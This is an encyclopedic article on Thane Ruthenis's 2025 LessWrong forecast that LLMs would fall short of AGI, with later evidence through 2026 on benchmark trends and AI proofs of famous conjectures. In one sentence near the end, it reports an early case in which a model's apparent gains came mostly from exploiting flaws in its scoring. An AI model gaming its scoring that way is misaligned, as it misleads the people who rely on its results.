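# Thane Ruthenis's bear case: the argument that large language models will stall short of AGI

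## What did the post predict, and how sure was its author?

*A Bear Case* is Thane Ruthenis's forecast of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), published on 5 March 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed the risks of advanced AI. The title uses the stock-market term "bear", meaning someone who expects prices to fall. Ruthenis expected large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to keep improving but not to become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Ruthenis suggested that anyone who already called the models of early 2025 "AGI" read the term as "autonomous", "transformative" or "innovative" AI instead.

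Ruthenis researches agent foundations, the theory of goal-directed minds, in the hope of averting a catastrophe from AGI, so the post is bearish about LLMs rather than about AI in general. It drew 167 comments, many of them long. LessWrong's curators, who select posts for wider attention, ranked it among the best bear cases they had read and guessed that it would be "quite interesting to re-read this in 2 years".

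### The setting in early 2025

An LLM gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict very large amounts of text. For years the main way to build a better model was to pretrain it with more data and more computing power ("compute"). OpenAI used this approach for GPT-4.5, which came out six days before the post.

A newer approach, using reinforcement learning (RL) to train models to reason, was about six months old. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, the company's first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it by having it attempt many problems and strengthening the patterns of reasoning that led to good results. The method is easiest to apply to "easily verifiable" tasks, where a computer can check the result, such as writing formal proofs or code that comes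 with tests.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described the two approaches as complementary and included scores showing that their benefits differ by task. On the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, the older GPT-4o scored 9.3%, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 87.3%. On a broad multilingual test of knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored higher than o3-mini, at 85.1% to 81.1%. OpenAI had already decided to combine the two approaches. According to Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025), OpenAI described GPT-4.5 in its roadmap as "our last non-chain-of-thought model".

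Other companies had followed quickly. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that it was Anthropic's first reasoning model and that Mistral and Meta were now the only big model developers without one. Ruthenis judged the recent releases, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, xAI's Grok 3, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's report-writing tool Deep Research, "largely in line with these expectations", but conceded in a footnote that GPT-4.5 had slightly exceeded them.

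### Bigger models and longer reasoning

Ruthenis predicted that pretraining with more compute would keep lowering perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but that the gains would have less and less to do with a model getting generally smarter. GPT-5 would be a smaller improvement on GPT-4.5 than GPT-4.5 had been on GPT-4. The same pattern would hold for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6, which Ruthenis thought companies might train by 2029 if the money lasted. Users would notice subtle improvements and benchmark scores would jump, but nothing would change the overall picture.

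The names in this prediction refer to amounts of compute more than to products. Ruthenis used "GPT-5" for a model with 100 times the compute of GPT-4, "GPT-5.5" for roughly 1,000 times and "GPT-6" for roughly 10,000 times, but already suspected that OpenAI would give the GPT-5 name to a combination of its existing systems instead. One commenter calculated that GPT-6 would need 3 million chips, 12 gigawatts of power and a training system costing about $300 billion if the multiple meant raw compute, which made 2030 a likelier date than 2029. Ruthenis replied that it meant effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms.

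Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning (RL) would "not meaningfully generalize beyond domains with easy verification". Training a model on some tasks would do little to improve it on others. RL would make LLMs reliable tools for particular fixed tasks, but the same models would fail badly outside them. Longer chains of thought, or feedback from another AI instead of an automatic checker, might help by some fixed amount, but they would not start runaway self-improvement in fields where quality is a matter of judgement. Ruthenis gave no dates for these predictions.

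The prediction about transfer depends on what counts as "easily verifiable", which Ruthenis defined narrowly in the comments. A computer can check whether one fully formal statement follows from another, but it has no comparable way to check that a conjecture is useful or that a subproblem is worth solving. In programming, it is easy to verify that code passes a given set of tests, but not that it does what the customer meant. An AI proof of a conjecture that humans had already written down would therefore be compatible with the prediction, however hard the proof, but an AI that came up with fruitful conjectures of its own would contradict it.

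### Mathematics

Ruthenis was least sure about mathematics, where being wrong would also most damage the bear case. In the post's one dated prediction about the field, Ruthenis "mostly" expected models to beat FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult unpublished problems, by the end of 2025, because it is "not that difficult". Ruthenis thought it might also take years.

Ruthenis also considered what would happen if companies stretched chains of thought to millions of tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write). Ruthenis wrote that this "may or may not lead to math being solved", but expected that it would not. Even if it did speed up the checking of conjectures, Ruthenis doubted that any paradigm shift would follow. Ruthenis admitted to not knowing how to estimate the consequences if AI did solve mathematics, and wrote that this "might invalidate the rest of my predictions".

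The post doesn't define "solved". Ruthenis came closest in the comments, agreeing that it would be a big deal if LLMs could tackle problems that take a mathematical field years, or the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Ruthenis was sceptical that the method would scale that far.

### Agents and jobs

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, for instance by writing and running code. Ruthenis's doubts about agents rest on a distinction between long tasks and tasks that cross a large "inferential distance", where many dependent steps of thought separate the start from the end. In a separate comment, Ruthenis called a task's length a "solid proxy" for this distance, but not the core of it. For Ruthenis, the hard part is keeping a stable picture of a project as it grows from something that resembles familiar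 patterns into "some sprawling, highly specific, real-life mess". Ruthenis calls these patterns "templates", meaning memorised forms of solution that a model applies to problems resembling its training data.

Ruthenis thought LLMs in 2025 were about as bad at staying on course as GPT-3.5 had been in 2022, but had more templates, which made them useful for slightly more tasks. More training would let them manage longer tasks, but only a little longer at a time and at a steeply, perhaps exponentially, rising cost. He expected LLMs to automate some parts of software engineering, such as building simple standard apps, and expected attempts to automate all of it to run into the problem of inferential distance.

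Ruthenis therefore expected LLMs to be very useful tools, deeply embedded in software and the wider economy by the 2030s. A few narrow occupations might change greatly or disappear, but there would be no broadly capable agents and no autonomous "10x engineers", programmers' slang for a colleague ten times as productive as the average. An experienced programmer with AI tools might do the work of a small team, in which case companies would want fewer juniors. Ruthenis thought this much less significant than an AI that could replace a junior, because only the replacement would have to complete whole tasks on its own.

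Ruthenis also thought mass layoffs were possible, perhaps encouraged by OpenAI's publicity. Ruthenis expected these to be a mistake, and the companies that made them to "crash and burn" while more cautious competitors took their business. One commenter feared that public services might never correct the same mistake, because the people who depend on them cannot go elsewhere.

Ruthenis declined to predict when an LLM bubble would burst, because the AI companies had plenty of money and, Ruthenis thought, believed their own publicity. The post warns that important-looking breakthroughs would keep arriving and would impress even experts, but that about 80% of each would turn out to be hype on closer inspection or once its practical effects were due. Reports of AI models innovating on their own would prove misleading or cherry-picked, though human researchers would find many innovative uses for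 deep learning, perhaps mostly in biotechnology. The warning about hype makes the forecast harder to score, because it gives readers a reason to discount contrary evidence before any exists.

### A different approach, probably in the 2030s

Ruthenis's final prediction was that at some unknown time, "probably in 2030s, possibly tomorrow (but likely not tomorrow)", someone would find a different approach to AI that does lead to AGI, and that by default everyone would be dead within a year. Ruthenis guessed that the missing insights were few and would take 5 to 15 years. Asked why the 2030s, Ruthenis said the date was a rough estimate based on the number and "size" of the ideas still needed, and added that without the enormous sums going into AI, "no AGI by 2040" would have been more plausible.

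Readers who agreed with the post about LLMs often disagreed with its ending. One called the claim about everyone dying "extremely overconfident", especially after such a cautious account of current systems, and another thought the ending did not follow from the preceding argument. A third saw no basis for the 2030 date and thought AGI might take decades and more than one breakthrough.

It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a different approach. Ruthenis's examples range from a "completely novel neurosymbolic approach", which would combine neural networks with explicit symbolic reasoning, to a "slight tweak to the LLM architecture". If a slight tweak is enough, an AGI that looked very much like an LLM could still fit the forecast, and people might disagree about whether Ruthenis had been right.

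### Eighty per cent

The post gives almost no probabilities, and one reader asked for some. Ruthenis gave his main estimate in the comments, about 80% for the overall picture. Several sympathetic commenters were less sure. One gave it roughly 60%, another about 70% with reservations about the final prediction, and a third 60 to 70%.

The other 20% went to the possibility that existing LLMs could reach AGI. Somebody might combine their short bursts of competence into a system capable of taking off. Or the models might already have the ability to act as agents, and the next simple trick might bring it out through prompting or light training. Ruthenis expected the probability of rival views to "evaporate by this year's end", meaning the end of 2025, but also admitted in a footnote to "nagging doubts" about being the one fighting the evidence.

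A commenter then asked for the easiest problem that Ruthenis was 95% confident AI would not solve by the end of 2025. Ruthenis named three things that AI would not do:

- Consistently suggest useful and non-obvious research directions for Ruthenis's work on agent foundations. The commenter objected that most humans cannot do this either. Ruthenis answered that it should not be so difficult for a human who had been forced to read the whole of the AI Alignment Forum.
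- Play games like Pokémon competently without training on them, purely through bigger pretraining and transfer from RL on mathematics and programming. Since Pokémon is probably all over the training data, Ruthenis added that a hard version of the test would use games released after the data ends.
- Stop failing at the whole class of "silly tricks", such as working out 9.11 − 9.9 or counting the r's in "strawberry", again purely through pretraining and transfer. The class includes altered versions of well-known riddles, where a calculator is no help.

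Ruthenis soon corrected the 95% for these predictions to 76%. The 95% applied only if the bear case was right, which was itself only 80% likely, and 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. But 76% is the chance that the bear case is right *and* AI fails a given test. AI could also fail the test if the bear case is wrong. If the probability of failure in that case is *q*, the full chance of failure is 0.76 + 0.20*q*. Another commenter guessed that AI would have an 80% chance of passing the Pokémon test if the bear case were wrong, which makes *q* 0.2 and the full chance of failure 80%. A prediction market on an easier version of the test, in which developers could train the AI on many video games as long as it then coped with a new genre, stood at 30% for success.

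### What would change the forecast

Asked what evidence would change the forecast, Ruthenis gave six examples "off the top of my head":

1. LLMs become useful for generating hypotheses in Ruthenis's own research.
2. Competent people measurably begin to follow LLMs' instructions on matters such as business ideas and research directions, where previously the people gave the instructions.
3. o4, the reasoning model that OpenAI was expected to release next, plays games like Pokémon without training on them.
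4. A model scores well on the "Millennium Prize Benchmark", presumably a joking name for the Millennium Prize Problems.
5. AI agents build a massive codebase that solves a novel problem without human hand-holding, or competent programmers all switch to "vibe coding", in which they describe what they want and leave the code to the AI.
6. The skills of reasoning models begin to spread in ways that are hard to pin down and "look scary to me".

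A commenter complained that this amounted to waiting for AGI and then admitting that it had arrived, with no intermediate steps to watch for. "Valid complaint, honestly," Ruthenis replied. The list was meant to show that the view was falsifiable, and Ruthenis did not expect anything on it to prompt a change of mind. Ruthenis thought this was more likely to come from some subtle observation or argument, as yet unknown, that on reflection undermined the whole model.

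Another commenter defended the list, arguing that an LLM might well pass some of the six tests without being AGI, because narrow programs have often done tasks, such as playing chess, that people thought required general intelligence. The commenter accepted that, as a result, nobody may be able to tell that AGI is close until the last moment. The complaint does seem stronger against some items than others. An AI that competent people take orders from is hard to distinguish from AGI, whereas Pokémon is a children's game, and a third commenter wondered why playing it would take AGI. Anyone can check whether a model has proved a famous theorem, but only Ruthenis can report whether LLMs have become useful in Ruthenis's research or have started to look scary.

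## Why did Ruthenis expect larger models to stop getting generally smarter?

Ruthenis accepts the scaling laws, the regular curves along which language models get better at predicting text as developers add data and compute, but rejects reading those curves as a forecast of intelligence. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, averaged over all the tokens. If a model gives the tokens that actually occur in a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is exp(−(1/n) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. Learning an obscure football result and learning to plan both lower perplexity, and the average doesn't show which of them the model learned. Ruthenis therefore expected perplexity to keep falling without matching gains in usefulness, and cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a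 measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

This shows only that bigger models might stop getting generally smarter. Ruthenis thought they would, based on how LLMs succeeded and failed in early 2025.

### Scattered points

Ruthenis adapted the central picture from Cole Wyeth, another LessWrong user. It arranges all possible problems so that similar ones lie close together. In this picture, the problems an LLM can solve form small, separate regions, each around a problem whose solution is in the training data. Ruthenis thinks LLMs seem to generalise further than this because nobody has a good idea of what the training data contains.

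Ruthenis argues that LLMs' abilities are uneven even within a subject, so he rejects the common defense that humans have weak subjects too. An LLM can do one task and fail at a nearly identical one, even though any human who could do the first could do the second. For example, in a well-known riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because "he's my son", and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. If someone rewrites the riddle to say that the surgeon is the boy's father, a model that relies on the version it memorized may still answer "his mother".

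This view is hard to refute because a defender can always suppose that the training data contained something similar to a surprising success. It also leaves open how far models can generalize from their training examples. Ruthenis allows for "some generalization", and a commenter suspected that models learn both more templates and increasingly general ones. A sufficiently general template would be hard to distinguish from understanding.

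### Why the models felt smarter anyway

Ruthenis attributes part of the impression of intelligence to personality. Users said that GPT-4o felt much smarter after an update that, as far as Ruthenis could tell, had only given it a better personality. Ruthenis attributes the rest to "eisegesis", or reading one's own ideas into a text. Someone who brainstorms with an LLM picks out the promising suggestion and reads the vague ones charitably. Choosing one idea out of sixteen adds only four bits of information, but Ruthenis thinks that those bits are essential and that an LLM left to itself finds the good idea no more often than chance. Because the missing contribution is so small, the flaw always looks easy to fix, and according to *A Bear Case* it has looked that way since GPT-3.5 or even GPT-2.

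A commenter who had tried LLMs on mathematical research every few months since 2022 disagreed. Until 2024, the models had produced fake proofs that only wasted time. Claude 3.7 could answer questions about a large set of notes, which helped the commenter get back into a project much faster than the usual day to a week. Claude 4 could turn the notes into definitions and a theorem, and often got the first step or two beyond them right. The commenter argued that it produced too many correct formulas for users to be merely reading meaning into its output. The commenter proposed that LLMs have a "conceptual resolution" that keeps improving. Image generators improved in a similar way, learning to draw a few people well while still making mistakes in crowds that are too large.

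Ruthenis agreed that resolution was improving, but thought it helped far more with reading a paper than with proving a theorem or choosing a research direction, and that the occasional good idea came when the human had already done 90% of the work. The commenter thought resolution was growing about as fast as ever, and that people noticed less because most everyday tasks no longer needed more of it. The commenter's view explains the same failures about as well as the scattered points do, and it is much less bearish because it gives no reason for progress to stop at any particular level.

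### Could agency be hiding in the models?

Ruthenis argues that if LLMs had even the beginnings of real agency, somebody would have found them in early 2023 with AutoGPT, a simple program that ran GPT-4 in a loop and had it set its own subtasks. Developers kept building more elaborate software around the models, with almost no results. Ruthenis takes the need for this software as strong evidence that there was no real agency to bring out.

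One commenter expected pretraining itself to produce agency, because text is written by people who reflect and pursue goals, and a model that predicted it well enough would have to reproduce their thinking. Ruthenis accepted this for a perfect predictor. He argued that for anything less, memorising random facts is an easier way to lower perplexity, and that developers would run out of data and compute long before further progress required agency. The commenter answered that the general solution is usually the easier one, since models learn to add approximately instead of memorising every sum, and that traces of agency are almost everywhere in human writing. Their remaining disagreement was about whether developers could have enough data and compute to get near perfect prediction. Perplexity can't settle this, because you can't tell from the number which facts or skills lowered it.

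Another commenter disputed the inference from AutoGPT, arguing that long reasoning had also seemed to be missing from LLMs until reinforcement learning brought it out. Researchers then found that 1,000 worked examples were enough to teach it to another model, which suggests that model already had most of the ability. Ruthenis replied that LLMs had shown some capacity for reasoning from the start, since adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved scores almost immediately, while no such phrase had turned an LLM into a good agent. The commenter objected that the phrase had produced something much weaker. A reasoning model can search for a solution over around 100,000 tokens and use each dead end to avoid similar ones, and prompting alone had never achieved that.

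The commenter's argument seems stronger. Failure with a crude tool is weak evidence that an ability is absent, and Ruthenis kept part of the remaining 20% for this possibility. The AutoGPT argument also looks weaker because programmers began to trust AI agents with substantial projects at the end of 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) knew of no better explanation for this change than more scale and more reinforcement learning. AutoGPT's failure was a poor guide to what training could do, although we still don't know whether the training drew out an old ability or created a new one.

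A third commenter agreed with almost everything Ruthenis had written about LLMs but still expected human-level AGI fairly soon. The commenter compared an LLM to a genius who can't form new memories or stay on task. In this view, an LLM corresponds to the back of the human cortex and lacks counterparts to the parts of the brain that handle self-control, one-shot learning and decisions. Developers could add these with known techniques, such as a searchable store of past events and repeated fine-tuning, and might run such an agent all day for $20 to $30.

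Other readers doubted it would be so simple. One asked where the training examples for long tasks would come from, and described an LLM that ran a program, got the right answer, and then repeated its own wrong answer with a made-up explanation about rounding. Another thought the missing parts might take two years or two decades, and that the lack of each one so far was evidence that it was hard to build. It is also unclear whether success by this route would refute Ruthenis, who allowed that the decisive change could be small.

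### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached a similar view of LLMs by looking at how companies train them. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel pointed out that AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Humans don't rehearse every program they might need. He argued that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

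Patel illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a standard problem and that a model could easily be trained to do this. Patel thought the reply missed the point that human workers are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each small part of each laboratory's work.

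One reply Patel considers is that the companies may only need to build an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how to learn from experience. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem humans have worked on for decades without success, and adds that an AI researcher does not need a consultant's PowerPoint skills. The other reply is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it for every customer. Patel accepts this for browsers and other common tools but thinks that most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company.

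The argument is weaker as evidence about what the companies believe, because a company that expected human-like learning in three years would still want to sell a spreadsheet assistant in the meantime. Wiblin also saw no progress on learning from experience before coding agents took off, so the lack of such learning evidently did not prevent that advance, though it may still matter in other areas. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI launched a benchmark based on a complex board game and reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that AI seemed to struggle to learn from its own attempts.

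Patel also expects a much less dramatic next step than Ruthenis does. Patel thinks a company will make a first, partial advance in learning from experience, competitors will quickly copy it, and human-level learning will take another 5 to 10 years.

### Aeroplanes and carriages

One of the thread's longest disputes was over whether AGI needs a sudden breakthrough. A commenter suggested that many small improvements to LLMs might add up to AGI, as evolution's small changes had added up to human intelligence. Ruthenis replied that evolution can move gradually between very different organisms because all of them are variations on a genome, but that technologies have no such common material. Nobody, Ruthenis argued, invented the aeroplane by improving carriages or the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. As an example from AI, Ruthenis gave the move from simple fully connected neural networks to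 the transformer, the design behind modern LLMs.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, answered that steady progress only needs many sources of small gains. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, competitors had cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations, which touched nearly every part of the system. The transformer had also arrived in stages, and Kwa saw practically no jump in a graph of perplexity over time when it appeared. Another commenter added that researchers had introduced attention, the transformer's main ingredient, three years before the transformer itself. The commenter thought machine translation was a better example of a sudden change, because from 2014 neural networks quickly overtook complex hand-designed systems that worked quite differently.

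Ruthenis withdrew the claim about common material and made a narrower one. He argued that AGI would come from a line of research that was currently out of favour, just as cars descended from earlier machines and not from horses, the best personal transport until then. Kwa agreed that a technology with a different ancestry often displaces the leading one, but pointed out that this doesn't make performance jump. Early cars were only a little better than horses, and Kwa thought rockets were the only real discontinuity among Ruthenis's examples.

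This matters for the post's prediction that everyone would die within a year of the breakthrough. Kwa calculated that if a breakthrough came in 2033 after eight years of little progress, AI would have to start improving about eight times as fast. The switch to transformers had changed the rate of improvement by less than a factor of two, and Kwa guessed that the next big innovation would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. Ruthenis declined to argue about a sudden takeoff, calling it a separate question, but suggested that performance tends to improve smoothly because a new technology reaches the market as soon as it is slightly better than the old one. That explanation supports Kwa's argument, because if it holds for AGI too, people should see the new approach coming while it is still only slightly better than an LLM.

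### GPT-5 and the pace since 2024

The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 was not the model in Ruthenis's forecast, which would have used 100 times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. Spending on reasoning training had come to improve performance more than spending on pretraining. Epoch roughly estimated that reasoning training let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, for example $20 million of it instead of $200 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the same reasoning training to a GPT-4.5-sized model, but Epoch thinks it lacked the time, the data and the spare compute for experiments.

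So OpenAI did not run Ruthenis's experiment in 2025, and the expense and a limited supply of chips may explain that better than any failure of scaling. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch's Josh You told Transformer that a run about half that size would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. *AI in 2025* (2025), the editorial of a yearly review of AI safety research, likewise judged that pretraining had disappointed people mainly because giant models were too expensive to serve and further training of smaller ones was about 30 times more efficient.

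The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough idea of the overall pace. It combines many benchmarks into one scale, so it can compare models even after they have outgrown individual tests. GPT-4 scores 126, GPT-4.5 scores 138 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the second gain was about as large as the first but took five months instead of two years. According to Epoch AI, the best non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year, while the best models have improved by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024. That is 2.3 times as fast, which is slightly more than Kwa guessed for the next big innovation and far less than eight times, although Kwa was measuring prediction error, not benchmark scores.

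Epoch's scores can also be used to roughly separate the effect of reasoning from that of pretraining. DeepSeek-R1 scores almost 7 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek built it from. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model of the same size, and the one that reasons at length scores 6 points higher. In these cases reasoning added about as many points as a year of the earlier progress. But the first reasoning version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gained only one point.

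Making models larger also seems to have kept improving them. GPT-4.5, which doesn't use a long chain of thought, scores 8 points more than the last 2024 version of GPT-4o. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in 2026, the company's own version of the index showed six months' progress in three. Wiblin attributes this to a new and much larger pretrained model, rumoured to have five times as many parameters as its predecessor, and notes that progress then returned to its earlier rate. Claude Fable 5, the released model of that generation, is almost exactly on the existing trend line in Epoch's public index. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model of the same name to large bets on both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Lee gives that model 166 points in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which is again close to the trend.

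These numbers show no plateau. But Ruthenis had predicted that benchmark scores would jump and that the jumps would be meaningless, so the scores matter only if they reflect general ability. The evidence on that point is less favourable to the optimists. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found a speed-up on three of four measures, but those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and companies have concentrated their training. The fourth, built from unusual machine-learning tasks that allow five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. *AI in 2025* gives a low-confidence guess that only a quarter of apparent progress was a real gain in general ability, and that the rest came from leaked test questions and training aimed at particular benchmarks or uses.

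*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The evidence so far counts against the prediction that progress would slow, but it largely supports the suspicion that scores overstate general ability.

### Do the models still fall for silly tricks?

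Ruthenis had bet that LLMs would still fail at some silly trick questions at the end of 2025. *AI in 2025* reported that errors with individual letters were "nothing like last year" but still an occasional problem, so Ruthenis was right about letters, at least.

Counting the r's in "strawberry" is not a very good test of the scattered-points picture, because an LLM receives words in fragments rather than as individual letters. For that reason, a commenter compared such mistakes to optical illusions. The same commenter admitted that for a couple of weeks they could not say at once that 9.9 is greater than 9.11, and Ruthenis granted that quick human thinking has the same weakness. Altered riddles are a better test, because the model has all the information and only has to detect that the riddle differs from the familiar version. But a developer can also train a model on altered riddles, which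 the terms of the bet excluded.

GPT-6 Astra's score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 may be a much bigger problem for Ruthenis's account. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. If OpenAI did not train the model on similar games, it is hard to see which memorised solutions it could have used.

### The dates

Ruthenis's guess of 5 to 15 years puts the missing insights between 2030 and 2040. In March 2025, AI companies expected AGI much sooner. In the thread, Ruthenis quoted Anthropic's advice to the US government that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and attributed such dates to people believing their own publicity. By the end of that year, according to *AI in 2025*, the famous forecasters agreed on a range of 2 to 20 years. Patel expected AGI in "the next decade or two", which is, if anything,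 later than Ruthenis's guess.

Ruthenis is therefore not especially bearish about when AGI will arrive. A reader could accept everything the post says about LLMs and still expect AGI around the same time as many people who reject it. But if the post is right, people could not use LLM progress as a warning that AGI was near, since LLMs could improve for years without showing how close the other approach was.

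## Has training on checkable problems led to discoveries in mathematics and science?

Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models good at finding proofs without making them good mathematicians. A computer can check a proof but not whether a conjecture or subproblem is worthwhile, so developers can't directly reward models for judging this well. Ruthenis did not expect models to pick up that judgement.

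One commenter thought models would learn to choose useful subproblems indirectly. A model that keeps choosing useless ones will not finish a very hard proof, so rewarding finished proofs also rewards good choices. But a model that almost never finishes a proof gets almost no rewards to learn from.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a proof depends on six choices of direction and that a model makes each one correctly one time in ten. The model will find the proof and earn a reward once in a million attempts on average, and there is a 37% chance that it will earn none in its first million. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, a reward takes 100 billion tokens on average. But suppose the developers start with easier theorems that need only two such choices, where the model earns a reward once in 100 attempts, and that this practice teaches it to choose correctly half the time. It will then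 find the six-choice proof once in 64 attempts. The dispute is therefore about whether judgement learned on easier theorems carries over to harder ones.

Ruthenis did not count help with research as evidence that training on checkable problems leads to discoveries. When a commenter said they had found LLMs more and more useful in mathematical research, Ruthenis replied that the worrying sign would be a model producing new ideas on its own.

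### Could LLMs automate mathematics without being AGI?

Later in 2025 Ruthenis set out four scenarios for LLMs, with rough probabilities:

- "Already awake" (5%): LLMs are already generally intelligent, and steady progress will take them to superintelligence.
- "Impending awakening" (10%): they are not, but at some point further progress will suddenly make them so.
- "Sleepwalking Singularity" (5%): they never become generally intelligent, but they automate research on LLMs anyway and end up as something strange and very powerful.
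- "Dead to the world" (80%): they do neither.

The 80% also covered weak versions of the third scenario, in which the automated research leads to something disappointing.

Ruthenis now thought that LLMs could automate formal mathematics in all four scenarios. Given a precise statement, a model might prove in hours what would take a mathematician a decade. The mathematician would probably have to invent new concepts, and perhaps a new field. An LLM might not need to, because it can consider far more at once and knows obscure theorems from every part of mathematics, so it could often succeed just by finding the right existing tool. Ruthenis thought that inventing category theory or quantum mechanics was a different kind of task, and that LLMs could become very good at proving theorems without being able to invent theories like these.

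The new position keeps part of the March admission that solving mathematics might invalidate the forecast. Ruthenis still could not say how the world would change if stating a problem formally became almost the same as solving it. An industry that now spends six months and $50,000 building and testing each prototype might instead work through dozens a day on paper for $1,000.

But the new position weakens mathematics as a test of LLMs. If an LLM that is "dead to the world" can do a decade of proving in an afternoon, then its proofs are not evidence against the bear case just because they are difficult. Ruthenis changed position before the 2026 results, so the change was not an excuse for them. The main mathematical evidence that could still prove Ruthenis wrong is a proof by a model that contains ideas nobody had before.

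### From small improvements to the Riemann hypothesis

In 2025 there was little sign that training on checkable problems had led to discoveries in mathematics or science. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried an AI system called AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of the results with a few months' work.

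A year later, models were solving well-known mathematical problems. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, calls the first somewhat famous problem that an LLM resolved. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, another decades-old problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

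In September OpenAI's model solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the standard equations for the motion of fluids can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that this was only the second Millennium Prize Problem to be solved. OpenAI had begun training the model on 28 August. By 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems.

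On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the computation for an average result at roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. That figure excludes training and failures, but it is far less than a million attempts would require.

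On 20 November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, along with a more general version. In its simplest form, the hypothesis says that the number of primes up to *n* differs by not much more than √*n* from the number expected if each integer *x* were prime with probability 1/ln *x*. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem that researchers had regarded as a warm-up for it since the 1970s. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gives the bounds as exp(Ω(log<sup>4/3</sup> *n*)) for Anthropic's proof and exp(Ω(log<sup>5/4</sup> *n*)) for OpenAI's.

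The method scaled as far as the Millennium Prize Problems in about 18 months, though Ruthenis had doubted it would. Ruthenis's only dated forecast about mathematics was about FrontierMath, which now matters much less because its problems already had known answers.

### How people checked the proofs

*A Bear Case* had dismissed three early reports of AI innovation. In the first, most of the improvements came from the model exploiting flaws in how its work was scored. In the second, scientists had chosen a problem they already knew was ripe for solving, which Ruthenis considered 90% of the work, and then picked the right hypothesis from the model's list. The answer might also have leaked into the training data. In the third, the AI produced research plans whose crucial step amounted to "invent the Theory of Everything".

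These objections don't apply to the Riemann hypothesis. Nobody thought it was close to being solved, and there was no finished proof to leak. Nobody could have read a good idea into a vague answer either, because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

The proof was 17 million lines long. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and also found no errors, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the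 Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which also passed.

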